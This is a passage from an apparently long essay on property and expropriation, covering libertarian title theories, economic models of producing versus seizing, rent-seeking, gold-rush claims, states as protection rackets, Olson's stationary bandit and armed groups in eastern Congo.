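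Rothbard argued that if A steals B's horse and C takes it from A, C is not a thief. C should return the horse to B, but even if he doesn't, it is better for C to have it than A. Because Rothbard regarded taxation as theft, he thought anyone who took property from the State did the same service as C. He considered it hopeless to return the property to millions of taxpayers in the right proportions, so he often preferred to give it to innocent people who were already using it. State universities would go to their students or teachers, with priority for the students because they had paid part of the cost.

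Rothbard thought some private organisations deserved the same fate. They included Columbia University, which drew nearly two-thirds of its income from the government, and the arms manufacturer General Dynamics. He suggested that any organisation that got half its revenue from the State might count as public. He reasoned that if the government nationalised such firms, one gang of thieves would only be robbing another, so he was willing to let it do so.

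The threshold of fifty per cent does not follow from first use and voluntary transfer. The plan for the universities also rewards students at the expense of taxpayers, whom Rothbard himself considered the victims. His argument was stronger for the Russian serfs freed in 1861 and the American slaves freed after the Civil War, whose masters kept the land they had worked. Unlike Polk's hired men, who had no claim to the logs because they had sold their labour, the slaves had sold nothing, and Rothbard concluded that the plantations should have been theirs. He did not discuss the Native Americans from whom settlers had taken much of that land, though his theory would give them or their heirs a prior claim wherever they had used it.

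Kevin Carson, a left-wing libertarian, extends the argument in *Libertarian Property and Privatization* (The Anarchist Library), asking whether giant corporations that owe most of their profits to the State hold legitimate property or the proceeds of theft. Rothbard himself later put the burden of proof on the challenger. Kinsella (2010) compares the 1969 article with Rothbard's 1974 position and quotes a passage in which existing owners keep "a fully moral right" unless victims or their heirs present "an authenticated, demonstrable, and specific claim". Kinsella believes that Rothbard added this to stop people from using old crimes to justify general redistribution of wealth.

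The condition makes sense in a courtroom. A judge who takes a farm from its holder has to give it to somebody, and a stranger with no connection to the crime has no better claim than the holder. But a bad title is still bad when nobody has a better claim. The lack of a better claimant shows only that no particular person should get the farm. Suppose we know that an army drove a people off a province, but we can no longer tell which family held which field. The survivors' descendants still have a complaint as a group, and they could be paid out of the province's rents without anyone having to match families with fields.

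Nozick took this possibility more seriously. He admitted that he had no full theory of rectification, and that nobody could use his account to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that no past injustice justified the scheme. He suggested, as a rough rule, that a society make its worst-off group as well off as possible, on the assumption that victims of injustice and their descendants are likely to be in it. He thought socialism would be too heavy a punishment for our sins, but that past wrongs might require a more extensive state for a time, which is a large exception in a book that defends a minimal state.

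Other defenders of the market justify property without claiming that it began justly. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, Rothbard's teacher, admitted in *Socialism* (1922) that ownership goes back to occupation and violence, but denied that this was a reason to abolish it. Like Hume, he defended property by pointing to the benefits of a settled rule about who has what.

This reply also answers G. A. Cohen's objection, because a convention can be justified by its results without any prior claim about freedom or desert. Rothbard rejected the reply because he thought an economist who endorses every settled title must also endorse the thief's, and has no answer to the king of Ruritania. The appeal to convention creates another problem for libertarians. If good effects justify property, they might also justify a tax on land rent or a limit on inheritance, and opponents would have to show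 that these measures do harm.

### Widerquist and McCall on the first owners

Locke, Rothbard and Nozick all pictured a lone individual who takes something out of nature. In *The Prehistory of Private Property* (2021), the philosopher Karl Widerquist and the anthropologist Grant McCall use evidence from archaeology and anthropology to argue that the people who first cleared and farmed land usually did so as communities. A family might have the right to plant a plot while its neighbours kept the right to graze animals on it after the harvest, gather wood there or cross it. Individual ownership with a general right to exclude came much later in most places. Chiefs, lords, colonial governments and parliaments imposed it, often by force, on people who already had claims to the land.

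If that is right, first use often favours the village's claim over the landlord's. A lord who enclosed a common took ground from its first users, and by Rothbard's principles their heirs could demand it back. The findings also undermine the assumption that a tax or a communal rule must be a later intrusion on private title, since shared control may be the older arrangement.

Libertarians can answer that a group may own land as validly as a person can, and may later divide or sell it. The villagers on the Mosel whom Engels described divided their fields peacefully. Much of the evidence about early farmers also comes from small societies that anthropologists observed in recent centuries, and these may differ from the first settlers of Mesopotamia. But this uncertainty also weakens the libertarian case, because someone who bases his title on a chain of voluntary transfers from a first user cannot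 assume the chain is sound merely because evidence of the early transfers is missing.

Widerquist and McCall had already tested Nozick's proviso in *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017). The proviso requires the poorest people under private property to be at least as well off as they would be if land were open to all. They concluded that the poorest people in modern states are not clearly as well off as people in small stateless societies. The comparison is hard because hunter-gatherers lost many of their children, while a homeless man in a rich city may have access to a hospital. But he has no right to hunt, build a hut or plant a garden anywhere within reach, and the proviso requires somebody to show that what he has received in exchange is worth at least as much.

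## Economists model making and taking together, 1954 to 2026

In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to "the appropriation of goods produced by others". A generation earlier, Francis Edgeworth had made a similar distinction, writing that a self-interested person who acts with the consent of the people he affects is making a contract, and one who acts without it is, in a wide sense, at war with them. Economists went on to study the contracts, and Hirshleifer notes that the words "crime", "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, the leading English textbook of its day.

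The economists who brought taking back into their theory assumed that people would farm or fight, depending on which gained them more, and asked how much of each they would do. Rothbard and Nozick, by contrast, began with title to property.

### The cost of trying to get a transfer

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo made an early attempt to model production and appropriation together in *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution* (1954). According to the University of Oslo's *Main research areas*, he wanted to explain why some regions are rich and others poor without assuming that their people behave differently. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, believe he was the first economist to model the choice between producing and appropriating, but say this work had no discernible impact. Moene (2012) returned to Haavelmo's work in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution*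 and added grabbing to a model of development, in which small differences in resources and institutions can leave similar countries at very different levels of development.

Gordon Tullock, an American, came to the subject because economists kept finding that tariffs and monopolies did very little harm. In a made-up example of their reasoning, a government gives one firm the only licence to sell salt. The firm raises the price from ten francs a sack to twelve, and sales fall from 100 sacks to ninety. The ten sacks no longer sold would have been worth about eleven francs each to their buyers and cost ten francs each to supply, so society loses about ten francs. The buyers of the other ninety sacks pay 180 francs more than before, but the firm receives that money, so economists counted it as a transfer, not a loss.

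Tullock objected in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967). A stolen silver dish still exists, and the burglar may enjoy it as much as its owner did, but the chance of such gains draws people into burglary and leads householders to buy locks. In the same way, firms will spend money to win the salt licence, and salt buyers may spend money to stop them. Bastiat's shopkeeper would also have had to pay for his campaign against Belgian cloth. Tullock's *The Cost of Transfers* (1971) extended the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. Economists now call spending resources to obtain a transfer "rent-seeking", a term Anne Krueger introduced in 1974.

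Suppose two firms compete for the salt licence, worth 180 francs, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each will then spend 45 francs, a quarter of the prize, so together they use up half of it. With ten firms, the total rises to nine-tenths. The loss is smaller if the money goes on bribes, since a bribe is a transfer to an official, though people may then spend time and money competing to become the official.

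In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) cite an estimate that Americans spent about a quarter of national income in 1985 on bringing about or preventing transfers outside the market. The estimate includes both the burglar's crowbar and the householder's lock. How much of this spending was waste is hard to say. A lawyer who opposes the salt licence uses as many hours as the lawyer who applies for it, and may save the public more than he costs. One can measure the resources people divert to such contests, but calling the diversion bad requires a judgement about what the winner gets.

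### Two neighbours and a harvest

Hirshleifer credits Winston Bush and Lawrence Mayer (1974) with an early account of a "natural equilibrium" among people who steal from one another. Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas were among the economists who later developed such accounts into a standard model. Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out its simplest version, which has two people and no government.

Call them neighbours, and give each of them R days of labour. A day in the field yields one sack of grain, and a day in the smithy yields one unit of arms. If the first neighbour spends g₁ days on arms and the second spends g₂, they harvest 2R − g₁ − g₂ sacks between them. Neither can rely on a court, so arms decide who gets the grain. The first neighbour's share is

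g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)

This formula, called a contest function, turns each side's spending on force into its share of what they are fighting over. The exponent m measures how decisive arms are. If one neighbour has twice as many arms as the other, he gets two-thirds of the grain when m is 1, but about 59 per cent when m is 0.5.

Each neighbour takes the other's arms as given and keeps adding to his own until another day in the smithy no longer pays. That day raises his share of the whole harvest. It also shrinks the harvest by one sack, but he bears only part of this loss, because some of that sack would have gone to his neighbour. For the first neighbour, gain and loss balance when

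[m g₁ᵐ⁻¹ g₂ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)²] × (2R − g₁ − g₂) = g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)

The neighbours are alike, so both will choose the same amount, g. The expression in square brackets then reduces to m/4g, the harvest is 2(R − g), and each share is one half. The condition becomes m(R − g)/2g = ½, which gives

g = mR / (1 + m)

Each neighbour consumes what is left, R − g, which equals R/(1 + m).

If each has 100 days and m equals 1, both spend 50 days on arms and eat 50 sacks. If their property were secure, each would eat 100. When m equals 0.5, arms are less effective, so each spends only about 33 days on them and eats about 67 sacks.

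Neither neighbour can do better by changing his arms alone. If one cuts his from fifty to forty while the other keeps fifty, the harvest grows to 110 sacks, but his share drops to four-ninths, leaving him about forty-nine. If he raises them to sixty, he gets more than half of a harvest of ninety, again about forty-nine. Total disarmament would be best for both, but it would not last, because the first man to make a spear could take nearly 200 sacks.

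The neighbours don't have to use their arms, either. If they care only about how much grain they can expect on average, they will be as content to divide the harvest in proportion to their arms as to fight for all of it. Two equally armed farmers could therefore live in peace, each with half the grain, while both remain fully armed.

### The same arms guard and seize

The model separates making from taking, as Bastiat and Oppenheimer wanted to do. Work in the field produces grain, while work in the smithy only moves it between the neighbours, so they would have twice as much to eat if both smithies closed. This supports the output test.

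The model does not separate protection from plunder. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out in a note that a neighbour's share can be read both as the fraction of his own crop he manages to defend and as the fraction of the other's crop he manages to confiscate. In the example with m equal to 1, each man grows fifty sacks, keeps twenty-five of them and takes twenty-five of his neighbour's. He does both with the same fifty units of arms, and the equations do not divide those units between defence and attack.

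To separate making from taking, we have to add who owns what. If each man owns what he grows, each has robbed the other of twenty-five sacks. But if the second man's field has a history like that of the farmer and the raider, the twenty-five sacks the first man takes may be rent he is owed, even though the spending, the harvest and the meals are the same in both cases.

Some economists have modelled attack and defence as separate activities. Hirshleifer believes that Göran Skogh and Charles Stuart (1982) were the first to include both. Separating them is more realistic, since a wall is useless for stealing grain. But a wall protects stolen grain as well as home-grown grain, and a robber may need one more than a farmer does. So even if a device can only defend, we can't infer whether its user has title to what he is defending.

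### The poor neighbour and the unproductive one

Oddly, neighbours who start out unequal can still end up with equal shares of the harvest in this model. Let one have 140 days and the other sixty, with m equal to 1. Both still spend fifty days on arms, because they are fighting over the same harvest and an extra spear is worth as much to one as to the other. The richer man farms for ninety days, the poorer man farms for ten, and each eats fifty sacks. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. If the poorer man has less than a third of what the richer man has, he has too few days to match the richer man's arms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also note that the shares may not be exactly equal under a more realistic description of farming.

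In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), Yvonne Durham, Jack Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested this prediction in a laboratory. They gave pairs of people unequal endowments to divide between joint production and fighting over the product. The poorer players tended to gain on the richer ones when fighting was not very decisive, and the richer players pulled ahead when it was highly decisive, as the model predicts. The players had no property rules to appeal to, so the experiment tested how people respond to the model's incentives, not whether real neighbours face them.

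Differences in skill matter more for the argument about production. Suppose both neighbours again have 100 days, but the first grows four sacks a day and the second grows one. The first man gives up four sacks for each day he spends in the smithy and the second gives up only one, so the second makes more arms, about eighty-three units to the first man's forty-two. The harvest falls from a possible 500 sacks to 250, and the worse farmer gets two-thirds of it, about 167 sacks. With secure property he would have had only the 100 he could grow.

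Skaperdas and Vaidya use this result to question the common belief that people who earn more must be more productive. They mention knights and lords, who lived better than the peasants who fed them. They also report Francisco Gonzalez's argument that people may turn down a better technology, even a free one, because becoming more productive would weaken them in the struggle over the product. They write that the water mill was in use in the Roman world by the first century but did not spread generally until the eleventh. This delay fits Gonzalez's argument, but it has other possible explanations, such as the cost of building mills.

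The worse farmer would refuse secure property for everybody unless somebody made up his loss. The better farmer could do this by promising him 200 of the 500 sacks the two could grow each year in peace, and would still have 300 instead of 83. If each man has title to his own crop, half of those 200 sacks already belong to the worse farmer and the other half are protection money. If neither has title to anything before they agree, the payment is part of the agreement that creates their property.

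### Gold claims in California

The model has no rule about who owns what, and economists have looked for places where people had to make such rules themselves. Gold seekers began arriving in California in 1848, when it had hardly any government to enforce ownership, and the economist John Umbeck treated their camps as a test. In *The California Gold Rush* (1977), he took exclusivity as the key to the idea of a property right. In the article *Might Makes Rights* (1981), he argued that a miner could hold only what he could defend.

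Because revolvers made the miners roughly equal as fighters, this theory predicts that none of them would settle for ground worth much less than his neighbour's. Claims would therefore be small where the gold was rich and larger where it was poor, and they would shrink as more men arrived. Umbeck compared the rules that miners in different districts had agreed on and found that they generally followed this pattern.

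Equal claims are weak evidence that force determined the division, though, because miners voting at a public meeting might also have chosen it out of fairness. *Efficiency and/or Fairness?*, a study of mining and water claims in the camps, concludes that the codes were meant to let many people take part but also responded to the advantages of working on a larger scale. Umbeck could reply that the meeting prevailed because it had more guns than any one miner. That may be so, but the record would look the same whether miners obeyed from fear or because they thought the rules were fair.

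McDowell (2024), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, also revises earlier accounts of what the miners owned, writing that their claims in 1848 and 1849 were barely more than rights of use. She argues that both claim holders and claim-jumpers followed strict rules from the beginning and that the miners were remarkably law-abiding, contrary to the legend of a miner shooting anyone who stepped on his ground.

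Claim-jumping meant taking over a claim that somebody else held. According to Clay and Wright, in *Gold Rush Legacy*, it became the most common way to acquire a claim, because the rules often favoured a jumper who would put the ground to more immediate use. *Order Without Law?* explains why miners might have wanted such rules. They were racing to find a few very valuable deposits, and most claims turned out to be poor, so a miner had reason to care about his chances of getting the next claim as well as about keeping his current one. The codes gave as much attention to jumpers' rights as to holders' rights, which led to constant insecurity and lawsuits.

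A jumper took ground from its holder without consent, so this was expropriation in the neutral sense. Yet if the holder had left the claim idle for longer than the camp's code allowed, the jumper was its lawful owner. The same act before that period ended would have been trespass, and only the camp's rule distinguished the two cases.

### When people agree not to take

Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson watched people try to make rules about property in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010). Participants in a computer-simulated village could produce two goods, exchange them, send each other messages and take what others had made. Everyone could become richer by producing only what they were good at and trading for the rest, but this also left goods that others could take. No outside authority protected their goods. Some groups established a convention against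 taking, then specialised and traded, while in others theft kept people poor.

This looks much like the convention Hume described. But the conditions favored his account, because the participants could talk, played for modest sums and could not hurt each other.

Skaperdas and Vaidya show how much a convention of this kind can reduce spending on arms. In their version of the contest, two parties divide a fixed income, say 200 sacks, by a rule that gives some weight to arms and the rest to an equal split. If only arms count, each side spends the equivalent of fifty sacks on them, as the neighbours did. If arms and the equal split have the same weight, each spends twenty-five. If only the equal split counts, neither side arms.

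The even split is fragile because one party could secretly make a single spear, attack and win all the grain that survives the fighting. He will hold back only if fighting would destroy at least half of the grain, leaving him no more than the half he would have received anyway. When war is less destructive, the rule must give some weight to arms, or somebody will break it. A society can avoid this if its members meet repeatedly and punish those who cheat, and Skaperdas and Vaidya think small communities are the most likely to do so.

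### Does a guard produce anything?

Most people live with some threat of theft, but not in an arms race with their neighbours, and they pay others to protect what they have. Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev called this work guard labour and tried to measure it for the United States. The broad definition in *Guard Labor* (2006) covers soldiers, police, prison staff, private guards and makers of weapons. It also includes supervisors, because part of their job is to make employees work, and even prisoners and the unemployed, because the fear of joining them disciplines other people. On this definition, guard labour took up roughly a quarter of the American labour force at the start of this century.

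In a 2014 article for the *New York Times*, they left out supervisors and the unemployed and counted 5.2 million people in 2011, or about one worker in thirty. The estimate thus ranges from a quarter to a thirtieth, depending largely on the definition. A foreman watches for idlers, but he also assigns tasks and decides their order, and the work would go badly without him even if every worker were honest. Counting him entirely as a guard presupposes that he contributes nothing to production.

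A night watchman, like a lock, is productive or wasteful depending on the baseline. If every thief in the district vanished, the farmer could dismiss his watchman and lose nothing, which suggests that the watchman produces nothing. But while there are thieves, he adds to the harvest, because without him they would take the grain and the farmer might not bother to sow the next year.

An essay published by the Independent Institute argues that the first baseline is irrelevant, because any sensible system for protecting property will need some spending by individuals, and a lock is cheaper than a policeman at the door all day and night. That is right, and given that there are burglars, a lock may be the best use of the money. But society still loses the steel in the lock because of the burglars.

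Some protection also works by shifting harm to others. If a burglar sees a heavy lock and goes next door, the householder gains what his neighbour loses, just as each farmer in the valley gains from an extra spear only because the other man's share falls. If both neighbours buy the lock, they may be back where they started. But a device that makes burglars give up burglary benefits the whole street, including people who did not buy it. The economist Steven Landsburg has used similar reasoning to argue for a public role in providing anti-theft devices. A critic on Mises Daily objects that Landsburg discusses the protection of property without any notion of a right to own it, and so turns property into a tool of social welfare. The critic has a point, since Landsburg's calculation would apply equally to locks on stolen goods, but the objection does not refute the calculation, because even a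 householder with a perfect title pushes the burglar towards somebody else.

National accounts do not show whether production can be separated from expropriation, because they count the watchman's wage as income along with the farmer's crop. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that a country where everyone distrusts one another could therefore have a lower standard of living but report a higher income than a country where everyone keeps their word.

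### What conflict costs now

In the newest synthesis of this research, Skaperdas and Vaidya argue that economists have been measuring distortions from taxes and trade restrictions, which are a smaller problem than conflict and organised crime. They report estimated losses of 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent of national income from taxes and 0.2 per cent or less from trade restrictions. Military spending alone was about 2.3 per cent of world income in 2023. One study they cite puts the average cost of violent conflict over thirty years at 8 per cent of consumption, and at around half of consumption in many poor countries. Another found that after the mafia moved into two regions of southern Italy, output per person there was 16 per cent lower than in comparable regions.

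These figures are strong evidence that force is expensive, but they do not all measure the same thing. The tax estimate is a loss net of what the government receives. Military spending is a gross figure, and some of it may prevent a war that would have cost more. To compare the two, we would need to know how much of that spending countries could save if they trusted one another, and the budgets do not show that.

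The survey also finds that exchange can make taking worse. If two groups in a country compete for land that contains oil, and the world price of oil is higher than the price at home, the country can gain by opening to trade and exporting. But trade also makes the disputed land more valuable, so both groups arm more heavily to get it. In the model that Skaperdas and Vaidya use, the extra arms cost more than the trade brings in unless the foreign price is a good deal higher. Evidence from Colombia is consistent with this. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that the 137 per cent rise in oil prices between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional 14 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality.

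This is awkward for anyone who expects peaceful trade to crowd out plunder. The foreign buyers' money is part of the reason somebody fought for the well, even though they may pay a fair price for every barrel and their purchase can look like an honest exchange by all four tests if one starts with the seller at the port.

Arming falls as more property becomes secure. In the contest over 200 sacks, if some authority guarantees half of them and divides that half equally, each party spends 25 sacks on arms instead of 50 and ends up with 75. Skaperdas and Vaidya take the guaranteed half as given, so the 75 sacks are counted before any payment to the guarantor. The calculation also does not explain why a guarantor strong enough to keep both parties away from 100 sacks would not take the sacks itself, a problem that arises with any ruler who taxes people to protect them.

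## The state as protector and taker, 1958 to 2026: bandits, taxes and institutions

The gang that a shopkeeper pays for protection keeps other criminals off his street, but it is also the group most likely to burn down his shop. The economic historian Frederic Lane and the sociologist Charles Tilly asked how different a taxpayer's position is from the shopkeeper's.

### Protection money

Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, noted that economic historians mostly counted goods and people. He treated protection as a product too, one that governments sell whether or not anyone wants to buy it. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, illustrates Lane's reasoning with a prince who needs 50 million pounds to hold off enemies and keep his subjects in line, but collects 75 million. In Lane's terms, the extra 25 million is tribute. Some subjects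 may profit as well. If a merchant pays ten pounds for protection and his foreign competitors pay their own princes fifteen, he has a five-pound advantage, which Lane called protection rent.

On this view, a tax can be partly a price for protection and partly a taking, but the government's books may not show how much of it is each. Lane expected citizens who controlled their government to keep both its costs and its tribute low, and a king to take as much tribute as he could. Officers who ran a government for themselves would raise their own pay, and their bookkeepers would record the increase as a cost of protection.

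Lane argued that taxpayers were customers because they could always refuse to pay and take the consequences. A shopkeeper threatened by a racketeer can do the same, so Tilly looked at where the danger comes from. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it, and a legitimate protector as someone who provides needed protection against a danger they have little control over. He thought many governments were rackets by this standard, because they often provoke or invent foreign threats, and their own repression and taxes may be the largest danger their citizens face.

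An arrangement can be a racket by Tilly's test even if it yields no tribute by Lane's measure. Suppose a gang collects forty francs a week from the shopkeeper and spends ten of them keeping rivals away. The other thirty are tribute. If the gang charged only ten, there would be no tribute, but the arrangement would still be a racket if the gang burned the shops of people who didn't pay.

The police seem to pass Tilly's test, since they did not create the burglars, but the tax collector threatens people who refuse to pay. If that threat counts, every compulsory tax is a racket. If it doesn't, a gang could pass the test by locking defaulters in a cellar instead of burning their shops. Feeling safe does not distinguish a state from a racket either. In a draft on the state's monopoly of force, the political theorist Billy Christmas quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote that she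 might feel as safe in a place smoothly run by the Mafia as people do under many governments. Christmas argues that theories which justify the monopoly on the grounds that it removes uncertainty have not explained why only a monopoly could do so.

The test is harder to apply to rival kings. Each protects his subjects from the other, and neither is solely to blame for the danger, but both peoples could save the expense of defence if both kings disbanded their armies. Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that hierarchical rule generally tends to reduce conflict among subjects and move it up to the rulers. Tilly reports that wars had raised the French crown's debt to about eighteen years of its revenue by 1715, and that British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

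Tilly found no clear line between kings and bandits in early modern Europe. Kings hired bandits to raid their enemies, and soldiers went back to robbery when the king dismissed them. The difference became visible only after rulers such as the Tudors had disarmed the great lords. He also argued that where ordinary people strongly resisted taxes and conscription, rulers had to concede representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which a gang's customers don't have. Tilly admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and hardly any evidence, so it is better read as a research proposal than as a finding.

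### The bandit who stays

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why people might prefer a bandit who stays to bandits who come and go. In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the roving army of a man called White Wolf, and most of his subjects apparently thought they were better off. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take from the same people again next year, so he gains by taking only part of the harvest and leaving them a reason to plant.

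He also gains by paying for some public goods. If he collects a third of any increase in income, he will spend another franc on roads or guards as long as it raises national income by at least three francs. His subjects would like him to go on spending after that, but he has no reason to.

Olson thought large societies had always got order this way. In a band of fifty people, each family gains enough from peace to help keep it. Among a million people, each person receives about a millionth of the benefit of whatever he contributes and bears the whole cost, so Olson did not expect them to create order by agreement, and he knew of no case in which they had. His ruler resembles Oppenheimer's bee-keeper, though Olson preferred to compare him with a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. (Ranchers also sell cattle for meat.)

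How much the ruler takes depends on what else he owns. Suppose a country would produce 100 sacks of grain without taxes, and people work less as the tax rate t rises, so that output is 100(1 − t). A ruler who lives only on taxes collects most when t is one half. Now suppose he also receives a share F of everyone's after-tax income, because he owns farms. His total income is

100(1 − t) × [t + F(1 − t)]

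A higher tax now costs him something as an owner. His income is greatest when

t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

| Ruler's share of private income (F) | Best tax rate | Total output | Ruler receives | Everyone else receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The collector gradually turns from a predator into an owner. If he owns half the country, he stops taxing, and an observer would see only a rich landlord. He ends up with half of what the country produces in all three cases, but his subjects are much better off in the last one because the country produces more.

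The example leaves out how he got the farms. If he seized them, he has done what Rothbard's king of Ruritania did when he abolished taxes and charged rent instead. The example also assumes that people work as hard on his land as on their own. If he takes half of every tenant's crop as rent, the tenants have the same reason to slack as they would under a tax of one half, and the gain in output disappears. So output depends on how the payment affects the worker, whether we call it rent or tax.

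Olson applied this reasoning to voters. A majority that earns wages and profits loses some of that income when taxes reduce output, so it will choose a lower tax than an autocrat would, even if it is just as selfish. Small groups are more dangerous because they bear little of the loss they cause. Olson wrote that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop taking until society loses a hundred times what the lobby gains. Bastiat's shopkeeper, with his ban on Belgian cloth, is in that position.

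The argument also requires the ruler to expect to stay in power. If he expects to lose power within a year, he gains more by confiscating any asset worth more than a year's tax on it. His subjects have little reason to trust a promise not to, because no judge can hold him to it. Olson concluded that only secure democracies protect property across generations, and he wrote that there is "no private property without government". That is too strong if "government" means a state, because the miners' meetings in California enforced claims with little or no state backing.

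### Coltan, gold and pillage in eastern Congo

Olson had mostly anecdotes, but later economists collected data in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government lost control of large areas in the 1990s. Armed groups there have robbed villages, and some have governed them. In September 2017 one such group, the NDC-R, had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It had an anthem, took a census, issued tax tokens, punished theft and set its business tax to compete with the government's rate.

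Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, asked what makes such groups settle down, using two changes in world prices that the groups had not caused. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which needed a metal from coltan ore, and the price of coltan rose from 90 to 590 dollars a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place for their money. A coltan miner digs about twenty kilograms a day, which porters must carry out in sacks, while a gold miner finds a few grams and can hide them.

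Ten surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mines, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village, trained local people who knew its past, interviewed six to eight households privately and then compared the accounts at a day-long meeting. Memory is still a weak source for events more than ten years old, although people are unlikely to forget which army ran their village.

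When the price of coltan rose, the groups first fought over the mines. The proportion of coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold districts. Then the winners stayed at the coltan mines, taxed the sacks at roadblocks and provided guards. Sánchez de la Sierra combined taxation, protection and a local monopoly of force in an index, and estimated that doubling the coltan price raised the index at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, where traders could fly the ore out. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent the money. They sold permits to work in the mines and taxed the food markets. Doubling the gold price raised the village index by 0.33 standard deviations. These results fit the argument of Mayshar and colleagues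 about grain and cassava, since in both cases rulers settle where they can find something to tax.

Whether villagers gained depended on who the bandit was. Sánchez de la Sierra built a welfare index from cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Compared with no stationary bandit, a militia raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations, and Congolese soldiers running their own rackets raised it by 0.32. Groups with foreign backing brought no detectable gain, although they provided security at the mines in 62 per cent of the years they were there, almost as often as the others. He attributes the difference to how much each kind of group cared about the population.

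The gains from militias, however, came mainly from large regional ones, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases. Villages' own militias were seen as legitimate in 75 per cent of cases but had no clear effect on welfare.

A second estimate of the benefit of a militia is much higher, at 0.71 standard deviations. It uses a 2003 peace agreement that required armed groups to withdraw, and rests on the doubtful assumption that the agreement affected some villages more than others only by removing their bandits. Villages under militias had been better off during the war, and the others caught up afterwards, but they might have done so simply because the fighting stopped. Even if the estimate is right, it compares living under a militia with being open to raiders in wartime, not with living under a working government, which villagers would presumably have preferred.

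Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, used the same data to test Olson's claim about time horizons. Until 2009 the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group some of whose members had taken part in the 1994 genocide, governed nearly all of a chiefdom the size of Rhode Island. It ran courts in almost every village and seldom attacked them. Its poll tax brought in about 500 dollars a year per village, six times as much as pillage. Then 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove the group into a nearby forest, where it could no longer tax the villages but could still raid them at night. Its pillaging of those villages rose by 350 per cent, while the rate in other villages did not change. A former fighter told the researchers that when a group knows it is about to lose a village, "we make sure to steal as much as possible".

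Only eighteen of the 239 villages lay in the group's territory, and it had rarely pillaged them before, so the large percentage rise began from a low base. But the rise is hard to explain by a change in the group's attitude, because the same group treated the same villagers differently once it had lost control of them. The published version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2025), describes the government's dilemma. Where the government negotiated with rebels, Henn and colleagues found no such turn to plunder, but the deals damaged its legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

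### Who owns income before tax?

A villager who pays the poll tax has bought or lost something, depending on what he would have had without the armed group. Philosophers have had much the same argument about income tax.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick wrote that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour. He argued that taking what someone earned in ten hours is like making him work ten hours for another person's purposes. He compared a man who spends his free time watching sunsets with a man who works overtime to buy cinema tickets. Few people would force the first man to give up his evenings to help the needy. Nozick asked why the state may take the second man's overtime pay, when the only difference is that his pleasures cost money.

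One objection is that a taxpayer, unlike a prisoner in a labour camp, can change jobs or work less. Nozick answered that having several options does not make a choice free if other people have wrongfully used threats to limit them. But the threat behind a tax on wages is wrongful only if the whole wage belonged to the worker, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with forced labour also does not apply to a tax on land rent or inheritance, since the people taxed did not work for that income.

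A tax for police takes hours of people's work, as any other tax does. Nozick tried to justify a minimal state without assuming a right to tax. He imagined people buying protection from competing agencies until one dominated. He argued that this agency could stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights by risky methods if it compensated them, perhaps by protecting them too. This explains how a monopoly of force could arise without robbery, but not why the agency has the right to charge a householder who would rather guard his own door. Bastiat left the same gap when he treated the police tax as an exchange.

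Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel attacked Nozick's starting point in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002). A salary of 50,000 dollars exists only in an economy with courts, contracts, companies and a currency, which governments use taxes to maintain. Without any taxation, the employee would not have had that salary, so it cannot serve as a baseline for measuring what the government has taken. Murphy and Nagel concluded that people are entitled to what a just system of laws, including its tax laws, leaves them. Their argument applies Hale's point about the legal basis of incomes to pre-tax pay.

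A libertarian can answer that depending on someone to protect your property does not make that person its owner. A farmer might lose his whole harvest without his watchman, but he owes the watchman wages, not the farm. The police protect people from assault, and nobody infers that the state owns their bodies. The state also depends on producers, since without them it has nothing to tax.

This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks a government may keep whatever it helps to make possible, but Murphy and Nagel did not think that, because they required the system as a whole to be just. The reply also works better for some kinds of property than for others. A man who grows beans on his own plot plausibly has a claim to them before any law establishes it, but an inventor has no patent to own until a legislature decides how long patents last and what they cover. Most large incomes today are probably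 more like the patent in this respect.

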